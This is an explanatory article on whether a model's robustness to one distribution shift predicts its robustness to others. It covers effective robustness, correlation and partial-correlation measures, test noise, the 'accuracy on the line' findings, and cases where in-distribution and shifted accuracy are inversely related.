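# Does robustness to one distribution shift predict robustness to others?

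## What is being compared when one model is called more robust than another?

A machine-learning model learns from one collection of data and is then used on another. Robustness is the degree to which it maintains its performance when the two differ. Researchers usually measure it with a test set that differs from the training data in some chosen way, and they call a model robust if it does well on that set. The same model might not do well on data that had changed in some other way, which matters because the people who choose a model rarely know what will change once it is in use.

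D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, repeated the last stage of training ten times for a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting values. The ten copies performed about equally well on the standard test images, but their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. A clinic with ten such copies could use a batch of photographs from an unfamiliar camera to pick the copy that performs best on that camera. That copy may not be the best one if the clinic's patients are older than those in the training data, or if its next camera is a different model. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, point out that there is no prior reason to expect a model that succeeds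 on one shifted test set to succeed on test sets with other shifts.

### The basic terms

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets later, as when a clinic buys a new camera. *In-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data, for instance a random tenth of the original photographs that the developers set aside. A *stress test* is a test set built to show how a model behaves under a particular shift, such as a few hundred photographs from the new camera. (D'Amour and colleagues use the term more widely. For them it also covers scores broken down by patient group, and matched inputs that differ in one detail.)

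Shifts come in two broad kinds. A *synthetic shift* alters existing test examples, for example by blurring the photographs in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled images for this research. A *natural shift* comes from collecting unaltered data in a new place, at a new time or in a new way. The usual example is ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating the procedure that had produced the ImageNet test set. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), most ImageNet models of the time lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while people do about equally well on both sets.

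Even for a single kind of shift, which model is more robust can depend on the shift's strength. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests image models on changes applied at increasing strengths. In one case, a vision transformer (a common type of image model) beats its rivals when the images look slightly like paintings but loses that lead at another strength of the same change. This is a *ranking reversal*, in which the better of two models under one condition becomes the worse under another.

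A training procedure is *underspecified* when it can return many models that perform equally well in distribution but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook model of an epidemic. Early case counts determine only the rate of exponential growth, and many combinations of transmission rate and length of infection produce the same growth. These combinations fit the early data equally well, but their forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude.

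Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of spurious features. A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the training data but fails under some shifts. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. If using the ink is the only way to get the best in-distribution score, then every well-trained model will use it and fail in the same way when the ink is gone, so choosing among the copies can't fix the problem. With underspecification, the copies fail in different ways, so a stress test might help in choosing between them.

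How much the choice matters depends on the size of the shift. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) contains a theorem about small shifts, in which the mix of inputs changes only slightly and the right answer for each input stays the same. Models that scored close to the best achievable before such a shift still do afterward, by a slightly looser standard. The clinic's problem therefore arises only when the shift is too large for that guarantee to apply.

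### Two models and two rankings

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use two imaginary models to show why robustness is hard to measure. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while Model B scores 90% and 76%. B is one point more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy drops by 14 points and A's drops by only 5. Taori and colleagues would like to call A more robust, which is a natural intuition, but neither shifted accuracy nor the size of the drop is a safe way to rank models as a general rule.

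Accuracy on shifted data mixes robustness with general competence. A model that is better at recognising dogs will probably recognise more dogs in blurred photographs too, even if it is no more tolerant of blur. The drop in performance under shift is also a flawed measure. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for trajectory prediction, points out that a weak predictor may degrade little because it performed poorly to begin with. In the extreme case, a model that guesses at random gets no worse under any shift. *ControlledShifts* therefore compares each predictor with both a naive one that sees neither the map nor the other road users and a version of itself trained without the shift.

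Taori and colleagues take a different route. They ask how well an ordinary model with 80% on the standard test does on the shifted test, and how well an ordinary model with 90% does. Write acc₁ for accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ for accuracy on the shifted test, and β(x) for the shifted accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model whose standard accuracy is x. The *effective robustness* of a model f is then

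$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

A model that does exactly as well as its standard accuracy predicts has an effective robustness of zero. To finish the example one needs a trend, and the one in this table is invented:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Shifted accuracy | 75% | 76% |
| Fall | 5 points | 14 points |
| Shifted accuracy expected from the trend | 68% | 81% |
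| Effective robustness | +7 points | −5 points |

The order depends only on how much the trend rises between 80% and 90% standard accuracy. If ordinary models gain more than one point of shifted accuracy over that range, A has the higher effective robustness, and if they gain less than one, B does. The two simpler rankings are special cases of effective robustness in which the trend is assumed rather than measured. Ranking by shifted accuracy amounts to assuming a flat trend, where higher standard accuracy brings no gain under shift. Ranking by the fall amounts to assuming that each extra point on the standard test brings exactly one extra point on the shifted test.

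### Where the trend comes from

Taori and colleagues fit β to what they call standard models, those trained on the usual ImageNet training set with no special aim of robustness. They leave out models that had a *robustness intervention*, meaning a change to training meant to improve performance under shift, and models that learned from extra data. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the fitted curve out in full:

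$$\beta(x) = \mathrm{expit}(w \cdot \mathrm{logit}(x) + b), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

Here expit is the inverse of logit, and w and b are the slope and intercept of an ordinary straight-line fit. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a step from 98% to 99% counts for more than a step from 50% to 51%. Taori and colleagues used it because they found that it gave the best straight lines.

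The size of the fall can be badly misleading. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) fits such a line to the baseline accuracies that Taori and colleagues had collected, averaged over several ImageNet shifts, and gets a slope of 0.76, an intercept of −1.49 and a correlation of 0.99. On that line, a model with 60% standard accuracy should score about 23.5% under shift, a model with 80% about 39%, and a model with 90% about 54.5%. The last figure is a slight extrapolation, since no model in the original collection reached 90%. The falls are 36.5, 41 and 35.5 points. Judged by the fall, the 80% model looks the least robust and the 90% model the most, but all three lie on the trend and so have an effective robustness of zero.

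This method depends on how well the line fits. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports tight trends on many shifts but weaker ones on some synthetic corruptions of small images and on Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides. Where the points scatter widely, we learn little about a model from its distance to the line. Sometimes a single line doesn't fit. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one particular ResNet-50 misclassified, and the trend bends sharply at that network's accuracy, so Taori and colleagues had to fit it in two pieces.

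### What an intervention gains

High effective robustness does not make a model useful. Suppose a developer applies a robustness intervention to model B and gets model A. On the invented trend, effective robustness rises by 12 points, but accuracy falls by one point on the shifted data and by ten on ordinary data, so the developer would have done better to keep B.

Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, *relative robustness*, which is the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention brings. For a model f and the version f′ that results from the intervention,

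$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

In the example, τ is −1 point. A better architecture may instead raise standard and shifted accuracy together, along the trend, which gives a positive τ and leaves ρ at zero. Taori and colleagues say a worthwhile intervention should raise both τ and ρ, but few models in their 2020 collection did.

Much of this is unnecessary when two models have the same in-distribution accuracy. The trend then predicts the same shifted accuracy for both, so shifted accuracy, the drop in accuracy and effective robustness all rank them the same way, whatever the trend looks like. The clinic is roughly in this situation. Most published comparisons involve models with different in-distribution accuracy, and the correction tries to estimate how they would compare if it were equal.

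### Three populations of models

The question "Does the model that does best on one shift also do best on another?" is incomplete unless it specifies which models are being compared. Researchers have asked it about three different populations of models.

The clinic's copies belong to a *seed ensemble*, a population of **identically trained models** that share architecture, data and training procedure and differ only in the random seed. Their in-distribution accuracy barely varies, so comparing their robustness requires little correction for it. If the copies score differently on a stress test, the cause is either chance differences in training or the noise of a small test set. The question is whether a chance difference that helps with an unfamiliar camera also helps with unfamiliar patients.

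Comparing **models trained by different methods** is a way to compare the methods. For example, one network might be trained on ordinary photographs, a second on photographs with added noise, and a third on images altered to fool it. If all three started from the same base model, relative robustness is the natural measure. Finding that training with noise helps on several shifts gives a developer a reason to adopt it, but doesn't help them choose among ten models trained that way.

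**Mixed collections of public models** vary in almost everything, including architecture, size, training data and method. Taori and colleagues assembled a collection of 204 models. Such collections are large and take little compute to test because the models are already trained, but the models also differ in general competence. *CNS-Bench*, for example, finds larger models more robust and attributes part of the effect to their higher in-distribution accuracy.

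When models are trained on different data, it is also unclear which test should count as "in-distribution". Shi and colleagues compared image models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a large set of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models mostly appeared to have greater effective robustness when the baseline was ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models mostly did when the baseline was accuracy on a YFCC test set. Each group looked more robust when the baseline test came from the other group's training data, because it scored lower on that test and its predicted accuracy under shift was therefore lower. Shi and colleagues propose predicting shifted accuracy from both tests at once, by fitting a plane instead of the line that Taori and colleagues used. In a similar comparison on small images, this reduced the ImageNet models' average advantage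 over the prediction from 3.9 points to 0.6 on one shifted test.

Boglioni and colleagues follow one language model through a single run of fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) and compare its successive checkpoints, the versions saved during the run. They argue that in comparisons across different pretrained models, size and overall quality can raise all the scores together and make generalisation look more uniform than it is.

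The choice of which models to compare can change the answer even when the data stay the same. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed this by studying how in-distribution accuracy relates to shifted accuracy on Camelyon17. They made a thousand models by taking ten networks pretrained with different seeds and retraining the last layer of each with ten further seeds, for between one and ten passes through the data. When they pooled the models trained for ten passes, the points formed a vertical line, because the models had nearly equal in-distribution accuracy but widely varying shifted accuracy. When they plotted each pretrained network separately and included every length of training, shifted accuracy fell in nearly all cases as in-distribution accuracy rose. An earlier study of the same dataset had found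 only the vertical line.

The correlation between two shifted tests can also depend on which models are compared. A collection might contain models from two training recipes, one of which uses far more data and scores ten points higher on both tests. Within each recipe, changing the seed might move the two scores by about a point in opposite directions. The scores would then correlate almost perfectly across the whole collection, and a developer could use either test to choose between the recipes. But a clinic that used one test to choose among ten models trained with the same recipe but different seeds would pick the model that does worst on the other test.

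## How is agreement between two robustness tests measured?

Researchers usually run the same models on both tests and compute a correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation lies between −1 and 1, and a value near zero means that a model's score on one test does little to predict its score on the other. Three versions are common. Pearson's correlation measures how closely a plot of one set of scores against the other follows a straight line. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's computed on the models' ranks instead of their scores. Kendall's correlation is the share of model pairs that the two tests put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

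The three can disagree badly, as these invented scores show:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 43% |
| Model 2 | 61% | 42% |
| Model 3 | 62% | 41% |
| Model 4 | 63% | 40% |
| Model 5 | 80% | 60% |

Pearson's correlation is 0.96 here, Spearman's is zero and Kendall's is −0.2. Model 5 scores far higher than the others on both tests, and that one point produces nearly all of Pearson's value. *MedGUIDE* (2025), a benchmark of clinical decision-making that uses all three measures, warns that Pearson's is sensitive to outliers. A developer who can't use Model 5 and relies on test A will choose Model 4, which is the worst of the five on test B.

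Kendall's values also tend to be lower than the other two for the same data. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether AI models can forecast the effects of changes to a company, compares how 12 models rank on the benchmark and on real changes. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is 0.92. The rankings agree on which model is the better forecaster in 89% of pairs, which gives a Kendall correlation of about 0.78. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, found a consistent gap between Kendall's and Pearson's values across many language-model benchmarks. They criticise calling agreement "high" above a fixed threshold, whichever measure the threshold came from.

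### Removing in-distribution accuracy

Two shifted tests will usually correlate in a mixed collection of models simply because better models do better on both. A *partial correlation* removes the part that a third score explains. Write I for in-distribution accuracy, and r with two subscripts for the ordinary correlation between two scores. The partial correlation between tests A and B is then

$$r_{AB\cdot I} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AI}\,r_{BI}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AI}^2)(1-r_{BI}^2)}}.$$

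The product in the numerator is the correlation that A and B would have if in-distribution accuracy were their only link. If A and B correlate at 0.90 with each other, and in-distribution accuracy correlates at 0.95 with A and 0.93 with B, the product is 0.8835. The numerator is then 0.0165, and the partial correlation is about 0.14. In this example, in-distribution accuracy accounts for almost all of the 0.90 correlation.

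The partial correlation is also sensitive to small changes in the input. Replacing 0.90 with 0.92 would make it 0.32, and replacing 0.90 with 0.88 would make it −0.03. Published correlations rounded to one decimal place are therefore too imprecise for computing partial correlations.

Boglioni and colleagues calculate the same quantity from the scores themselves. For each of the two shifted tests, they predict every checkpoint's score from its in-distribution score and take the residual, which is the actual score minus the prediction. They then compute Pearson's correlation between the two sets of residuals. These residuals are close to effective robustness, except that the trend used for prediction comes from the models being compared instead of a separate set of standard models. A positive partial correlation therefore means that models with more effective robustness on one shift tend to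 have more of it on the other.

### Why the scale matters

Comparing residuals requires a good prediction of shifted accuracy, and a straight line through raw accuracies often predicts it badly. On the ImageNet trend from *Interpreting CLIP*, a model with 80% standard accuracy should score about 39% under shift, but a straight line through the trend's values at 60% and 90% gives 44%. A model exactly on the trend would therefore fall about five points below the line and seem less robust than it is. If the trend for a second shifted test curves the same way, the model will fall below the line there too, and the two sets of residuals will correlate even if no model is unusually robust on either test.

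Researchers therefore often put accuracies on a logit or probit scale before they fit the line. The probit of an accuracy is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which that share of a normal distribution lies, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. A simple model explains why this can straighten the trend. Suppose that each test image has some difficulty, that difficulties follow a normal distribution, and that a model classifies an image correctly when its ability exceeds the difficulty. Let the difficulties have mean μ₁ and standard deviation s₁ on the standard test, and μ₂ and s₂ on the shifted one. Writing Φ⁻¹ for the probit and eliminating ability from the two equations gives

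$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = \frac{s_1}{s_2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1) + \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{s_2}.$$

This is a straight line whose slope and intercept depend only on the two tests. The logit curve has nearly the same shape, so the choice between the two rarely matters much.

Real data may not follow such a simple model. Boglioni and colleagues instead fit a flexible curve to the raw accuracies, though they report that using straight lines changed their results only slightly. Neither transformation affects Spearman's or Kendall's correlation, because both preserve the order of the models.

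### What a correlation is worth to someone choosing a model

Suppose a developer has k models, picks the one with the highest score on test A, and cares about performance on test B. If the two scores follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation r, a model that is one standard deviation above average on A is, on average, r standard deviations above average on B. The best of k models on A is on average m_k standard deviations above the mean, where m_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected gain on B over a random pick is therefore

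$$\text{gain} = r\,\sigma_B\,m_k,$$

where σ_B is the standard deviation of the models' performance on B.

For 50 models, m_k is about 2.25. If σ_B is 2.4 points, selecting on B itself gives the largest possible gain, about 5.4 points. Selecting on A gives about 4.3 points if r = 0.8 and about 1.1 points if r = 0.2. Under the same assumptions, the model selected on A will be worse than average on B less than one time in a hundred if r = 0.8, but roughly one time in three if r = 0.2.

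Training more models helps little. The expected maximum is about 1.54 for ten models and 2.51 for a hundred, and DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) prove close upper and lower bounds for other numbers of models. Doubling the number of models from 50 to 100 raises the gain by about a ninth, whereas doubling the correlation doubles the gain.

The formula also shows why the partial correlation is the one to use when models are equally accurate. In the earlier example, with correlations of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.93, if scores on B have a standard deviation of ten points across a large mixed collection, picking the best of 50 models on A gains about 20 points on B. Picking the best on ordinary accuracy gains about 21, so in this collection using the stress test is slightly worse than not using it. Among models with the same in-distribution accuracy, the standard deviation on B is only about 3.7 points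 and the correlation only 0.14. Picking the best of 50 on A then gains about 1.2 points, which is what test A adds for a developer who has already used ordinary accuracy.

### Noise in the tests

A test set is a sample, and a model's score on it depends partly on which examples happened to get in. The *reliability* of a test is the share of the variance in models' scores that comes from real differences between the models. Noise adds to the variance of the scores but, if it is independent across tests, not to the way they vary together, so it pulls correlations toward zero:

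$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\mathrm{rel}_A\,\mathrm{rel}_B}.$$

If both reliabilities are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.3.

Reliability can be far lower than that when the models differ only in their random seed. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and split the test images into halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points.

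Jordan separates noise from real differences using p_i, the share of runs that misclassify test image i. If a run's errors on different images were independent, the variance of its accuracy on n images would be the sum of p_i(1 − p_i), divided by n². Any variance beyond that, after a small correction by a factor of n/(n − 1), estimates the variance of the real differences between runs. On CIFAR-10, the runs' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and independent errors alone would have given 0.145. The estimated standard deviation of the real differences is only 0.033 points, which corresponds to a reliability of about 0.05. Two such tests would show a correlation of about 0.05 even if the true correlation were perfect.

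Differences between seeds are easier to measure on shifted data. In 1,000 identical ImageNet trainings, Jordan estimates a real standard deviation of 0.034 points on the ordinary validation set and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings. The underspecified part of these models' behaviour shows up mostly under shift, as it should if stress tests are to tell seeds apart. But using a perfect test to pick the best of 50 such networks could gain only about 0.6 points on ImageNet-Sketch.

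For a clinic, the size of the test set is likely to be the practical problem. For two-way classification, Jordan derives an approximate noise variance of half the error rate divided by n. A detector that is wrong on 20% of 500 photographs from the new camera would then have a noise standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If ten copies of it really differed by about that much, the test's reliability would be 0.5. (This is rough, because the derivation assumes that the share of runs voting for a diagnosis matches how often the diagnosis is right, and a shift can break that.)

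Noise in test A does harm because the developer may pick a model that scored well by luck. Noise in the test set for B only makes the relationship harder for a researcher to see, and doesn't change how well the chosen model works for patients. In the example with reliabilities of 0.5, the gain formula should therefore use 0.6 × √0.5, or about 0.42. The observed correlation of 0.3 understates how useful test A is.

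Noise can also raise correlations. Many synthetic shifts alter the same photographs, for example by adding blur for one test and fog for another. A network that happens to recognise a particular dog may recognise it in both versions, so the same chance success raises its score on both tests. The attenuation formula holds only when the noise in the two tests is uncorrelated.

A noisy measure of in-distribution accuracy also inflates partial correlations, because controlling for it removes too little of the effect of the models' general competence. Suppose tests A and B share only general competence, so their true partial correlation is zero, and they correlate with true in-distribution accuracy at 0.95 and 0.93. If the measured accuracy has a reliability of 0.9, the partial correlation is 0.43. At a reliability of 0.99, which is more realistic for a varied collection of models and a large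 test set, it is 0.07.

### Too few models

Even with perfectly precise tests, a correlation from a few dozen models is only an estimate. The standard 95% interval for Pearson's correlation among n models has the end points

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

When the observed correlation is zero, this gives:

| Number of models | 95% interval around zero |
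|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.63 |
| 30 | ±0.36 |
| 50 | ±0.28 |
| 200 | ±0.14 |

With only ten copies of a retina model, the clinic can learn almost nothing about whether two stress tests agree. Fifty models give a better estimate, but an observed correlation of zero would still be compatible with a true correlation of 0.28, which would make a difference of 1.5 points in the earlier selection example. If the observed correlation among 50 models is 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.39 to 0.75.

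Correcting for noise makes these intervals wider. An observed correlation of 0.3 among 50 models has an interval from 0.02 to 0.53. Dividing by 0.5 to undo the attenuation raises the estimate of the true correlation to 0.6, but the interval then runs from about 0.05 to past 1, and narrowing it would take more data.

The formula treats models as independent draws from some population. Checkpoints from one training run are not independent, and neither are different sizes of the same model family, so 50 such models may provide only as much information as a much smaller number of independent ones.

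A published interval may cover only some of the uncertainty in a correlation. *RehearsalBench* reports a correlation of 0.92 with an interval from 0.50 to 0.92, calculated by repeatedly resampling the real company changes while keeping the same 12 models. The interval reflects uncertainty about the test items but not the uncertainty from having only 12 models, and it treats the benchmark ranking as exact. Leaving out just two changes at US banks lowers the correlation to 0.73.

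### Scores near chance or near the ceiling

A correlation needs real variation in both sets of scores. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of OPT, a family of language models from 2022, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On WNLI, a test with two possible answers, the models trained on one of the two training datasets averaged between 49.9% and 50.9%, where guessing gives 50%. On another test, PAWS, they averaged between 46% and 49%. If every model is guessing, the differences between their scores are mostly luck, and a near-zero correlation with another test is not evidence either way about whether robustness carries over. A logit scale doesn't help, because it stretches differences least around 50%.

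Correlations can also be low because models score near the top of a test's range. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compares models trained to score the answers of other models. All of them reach 90–95% on one subset of the test, and the researchers say this is why that subset has low correlations with other benchmarks. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) examines five benchmarks question by question and finds that each is least informative about the models at the top of its range. A low correlation is therefore much easier to interpret when the paper also reports the spread of scores and the chance level.

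### Why the choice of models changes the answer

Narrowing the range of models' scores lowers the correlation between two tests even if the relationship between them stays the same. Suppose tests A and B correlate at 0.90 across a wide collection of models, and a researcher keeps only a group whose scores on A are a fifth as spread out. If the same line fits that group with the same scatter around it, the correlation falls to 0.38.

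In language-model benchmarks with results up to January 2024, Perlitz and colleagues found that two benchmarks agreed less on models adjacent in rank than on models drawn at random, and the gap was widest for small groups. The top three models almost never matched across benchmarks. For one pair of benchmarks, Kendall's correlation ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models were compared. More recent results look similar. *The Price of Intelligence* reports that, within a narrow band of ability, raw accuracy on one benchmark correlates at only 0.21 with estimated capability. In *RehearsalBench*, the models ranked fourth to eighth on real changes have nearly identical scores, and one model ranked second on the benchmark but fifth on the real changes.

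Larger tests can remove part of this disagreement. *STRABLE* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for models that learn from tables, derives how well two independent benchmarks of equal size should agree. The expected Kendall correlation approaches 1 as both grow, and the remaining disagreement eventually shrinks at a rate set by the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart. This result applies to benchmarks that would give the same ranking if they were large enough. Tests of two different shifts may favour different models however many images they contain, in which case larger tests only make the disagreement clearer.

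Perlitz and colleagues recommend measuring agreement on at least ten models sampled at random from the whole range of scores, and also reporting it within groups of 5, 10 or 20 models with similar scores. The random sample is suitable for checking whether two benchmarks measure broadly the same thing. A developer choosing among several equally accurate models needs the correlation among models like those, which may be much lower than the correlation across the whole range.

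## Do more accurate models do better on every shift?

Model scores on two shifted tests can be correlated simply because some models are more accurate in-distribution. Boglioni and colleagues call this source of correlation trivial. If it is the only source, a developer learns nothing from the agreement between the tests about models with equal in-distribution accuracy. The size of this effect depends on how closely shifted accuracy follows in-distribution accuracy, and in many collections of image models it follows very closely.

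### Thousands of models on a line

Most of the evidence comes from Miller and colleagues, who in 2021 trained more than 3,000 models and ran over 100,000 evaluations of them and their checkpoints. For each pair of test sets, they plotted accuracy on the shifted set against in-distribution accuracy, both on a probit scale, and fitted a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy, on that scale, that the line explains.

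| Training data | What changes in the shifted test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | New images collected by a similar procedure (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images from another source (CINIC-10) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Altered brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | New images collected by a similar procedure (ImageNetV2) | 0.996 | 219 |
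| YCB-Objects (rendered objects) | Lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras), pretrained models | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

The models ranged from vision transformers to nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests. On CIFAR-10.2, the older methods fell on the same line as the neural networks. Changing a model's size, regularisation or optimiser moved it along the line, as did stopping training after any given epoch (one pass through the data) or training on as little as 1% of the images.

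Older theory gave no reason to expect this. It usually guarantees only that a model's accuracies on the two datasets differ by no more than some measure of the distance between the datasets. The points could then fall anywhere in a band around the line where the two accuracies are equal, but they actually lie close to another line some way below it.

When the fits are this tight, scores on two shifted tests must correlate strongly with each other. Suppose the same models were evaluated on CIFAR-10.2 and the fog test, and the fits to in-distribution accuracy had R² values of 0.997 and 0.990. If the two sets of scores were related only through in-distribution accuracy, they would still correlate at 0.993. If models with equal in-distribution accuracy ranked in exactly opposite orders on the two tests, so that the partial correlation was −1, the ordinary correlation would still be 0.988. The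 two cases would be indistinguishable on a scatter plot of all the models.

The linear relationship between in-distribution and shifted accuracy does not hold on every shift. In Camelyon17, models look for tumours in tissue slides, and the shifted test uses slides from a hospital not seen in training. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the shifted test. The variation stayed high when each model was averaged over ten training runs, and strong data augmentation reduced it but did not remove it. The linear fit was also poor for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10, with Gaussian noise among the worst.

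### A Gaussian model of the line

To explain the line, Miller and colleagues offer a model simple enough to solve by hand. Take two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. An input x is a list of d numbers, normally distributed around μ for one class and −μ for the other, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ answers with the sign of θᵀx, so it is right whenever yθᵀx is positive. That quantity has mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, which gives

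$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1) = \frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

Now shift the data. The mean becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length one, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. Putting these into the same formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

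The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second is the classifier's distance from the line. It depends on the cosine of the angle between the weights and the direction of the shift, and in high dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. Miller and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance is at most

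$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, the values in their simulation, a classifier with 80% ordinary accuracy should score about 72% under shift, and one with 95% should score about 87.5%. If β/σ is 0.5 and the data have 100,000 dimensions, there is a 95% probability that the second classifier's accuracy under shift will be within about 0.1 percentage points of the predicted 87.5%. With 100 dimensions, the margin is nearly three points.

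Miller and colleagues treat one shift at a time, but the equation can also be applied to two. Among classifiers with equal ordinary accuracy, the order on each shift depends only on the angle between their weights and that shift's direction. If the two directions are unrelated and the classifiers differ from one another in random ways, a classifier's rank on one shift is almost independent of its rank on the other. Across classifiers of varying ordinary accuracy, the correlation between accuracy on the two shifts is then close to 1, but the partial correlation, which controls for ordinary accuracy, is close to zero. If both shifts push the data in similar directions, the partial correlation is high as well. So the theory that explains the linear trend gives no general reason to expect equally accurate classifiers to keep the same order on both shifts.

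It does suggest why Gaussian noise moves models off the line. Suppose the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. One classifier uses a feature with mean ±1 and variance 1, and another uses a feature with mean ±0.1 and variance 0.01. Both are right 84% of the time. If we add noise of variance 1 to each feature, the first classifier drops to 76% and the second to 54%. If the noise instead has the same shape as the data, doubling the variance of each feature, both drop to 76% and stay on the same line.

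Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10. The R² was 0.44 with equal noise in every direction and 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the images. This is good evidence that covariance matters for that corruption, but covariance doesn't explain Camelyon17. Miller and colleagues also say that a full theory would have to explain why accuracy follows a line under fog but not under simple noise.

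The derivation also assumes that the weights are independent of the shift's direction. This assumption can fail if an adversary who knows the models chooses a direction that hurts some of them far more than others. It can also fail if extra training data carries information about the shift, which can lift a model above the line. And it fails if the shift acts on something the models learned to rely on.

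### Better in distribution and worse under shift

Teney and colleagues argue that, more often than the literature suggests, models with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower accuracy under shift. This pattern was faint in the Camelyon17 networks they retrained, because ordinary training produced only a narrow range of in-distribution accuracy.

To widen the range, they trained 24 classifiers at a time on the same frozen features and added a penalty whenever two of them responded to the same directions in the input, which pushed the classifiers to use different features. In the resulting plots, accuracy on the shifted data rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a point, then fell.

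A small calculation in the spirit of their theory shows how a useful feature can do this. Suppose a model predicts a number from reliable features with an error variance of 1. The training data also contain a spurious feature equal to the right answer plus independent noise of variance 1. The best prediction averages the two, which halves the error variance to 0.5. If the spurious feature's noise variance rises to 9 under shift, the averaged prediction has an error variance of 2.5, while a model that uses only the reliable features stays at 1. The averaged prediction is then less accurate even though the spurious feature is still positively correlated with the right answer.

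Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such cases because of how they selected models. Researchers often train every model for a fixed number of epochs, pool networks that differ in general performance, and keep only the models with the best in-distribution accuracy. Different architectures can also learn similar features, so a long list of architectures may contain less variety than it seems to. Teney and colleagues direct much of this criticism at a large 2022 study by Wenzel and colleagues, which reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness on any dataset.

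The argument works well for Camelyon17. Teney and colleagues found falling trends there, but pooling their results hid these trends and produced the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. The scatter in Miller and colleagues' pooled Camelyon17 plot could hide similar trends.

This objection is much weaker against the tight lines. Miller and colleagues plotted networks after every epoch and varied the hyperparameters and the amount of data, and the CIFAR-10.2 line didn't move. They report the same for CINIC-10, fog, YCB-Objects and the satellite images. Pooling can't have hidden a large effect there either, because any falling trend within a group of models would have to fit inside a very narrow scatter. Their experiments didn't test whether models trained to differ from one another, as in Teney and colleagues' method, would also stay on the line.

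Teney and colleagues also found inverse patterns to some extent on four of five datasets besides Camelyon17, without the diversity penalty. On Waterbirds, where the background usually gives away the type of bird, and on WildTime-arXiv, where the shift is the passage of time, the epoch with the best in-distribution accuracy typically didn't have the best shifted accuracy. A developer who used in-distribution accuracy to decide when to stop training, as is usual, would lose robustness on these datasets. Teney and colleagues concede that it is hard to estimate how often this happens in general.

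### Spurious features and wrong labels

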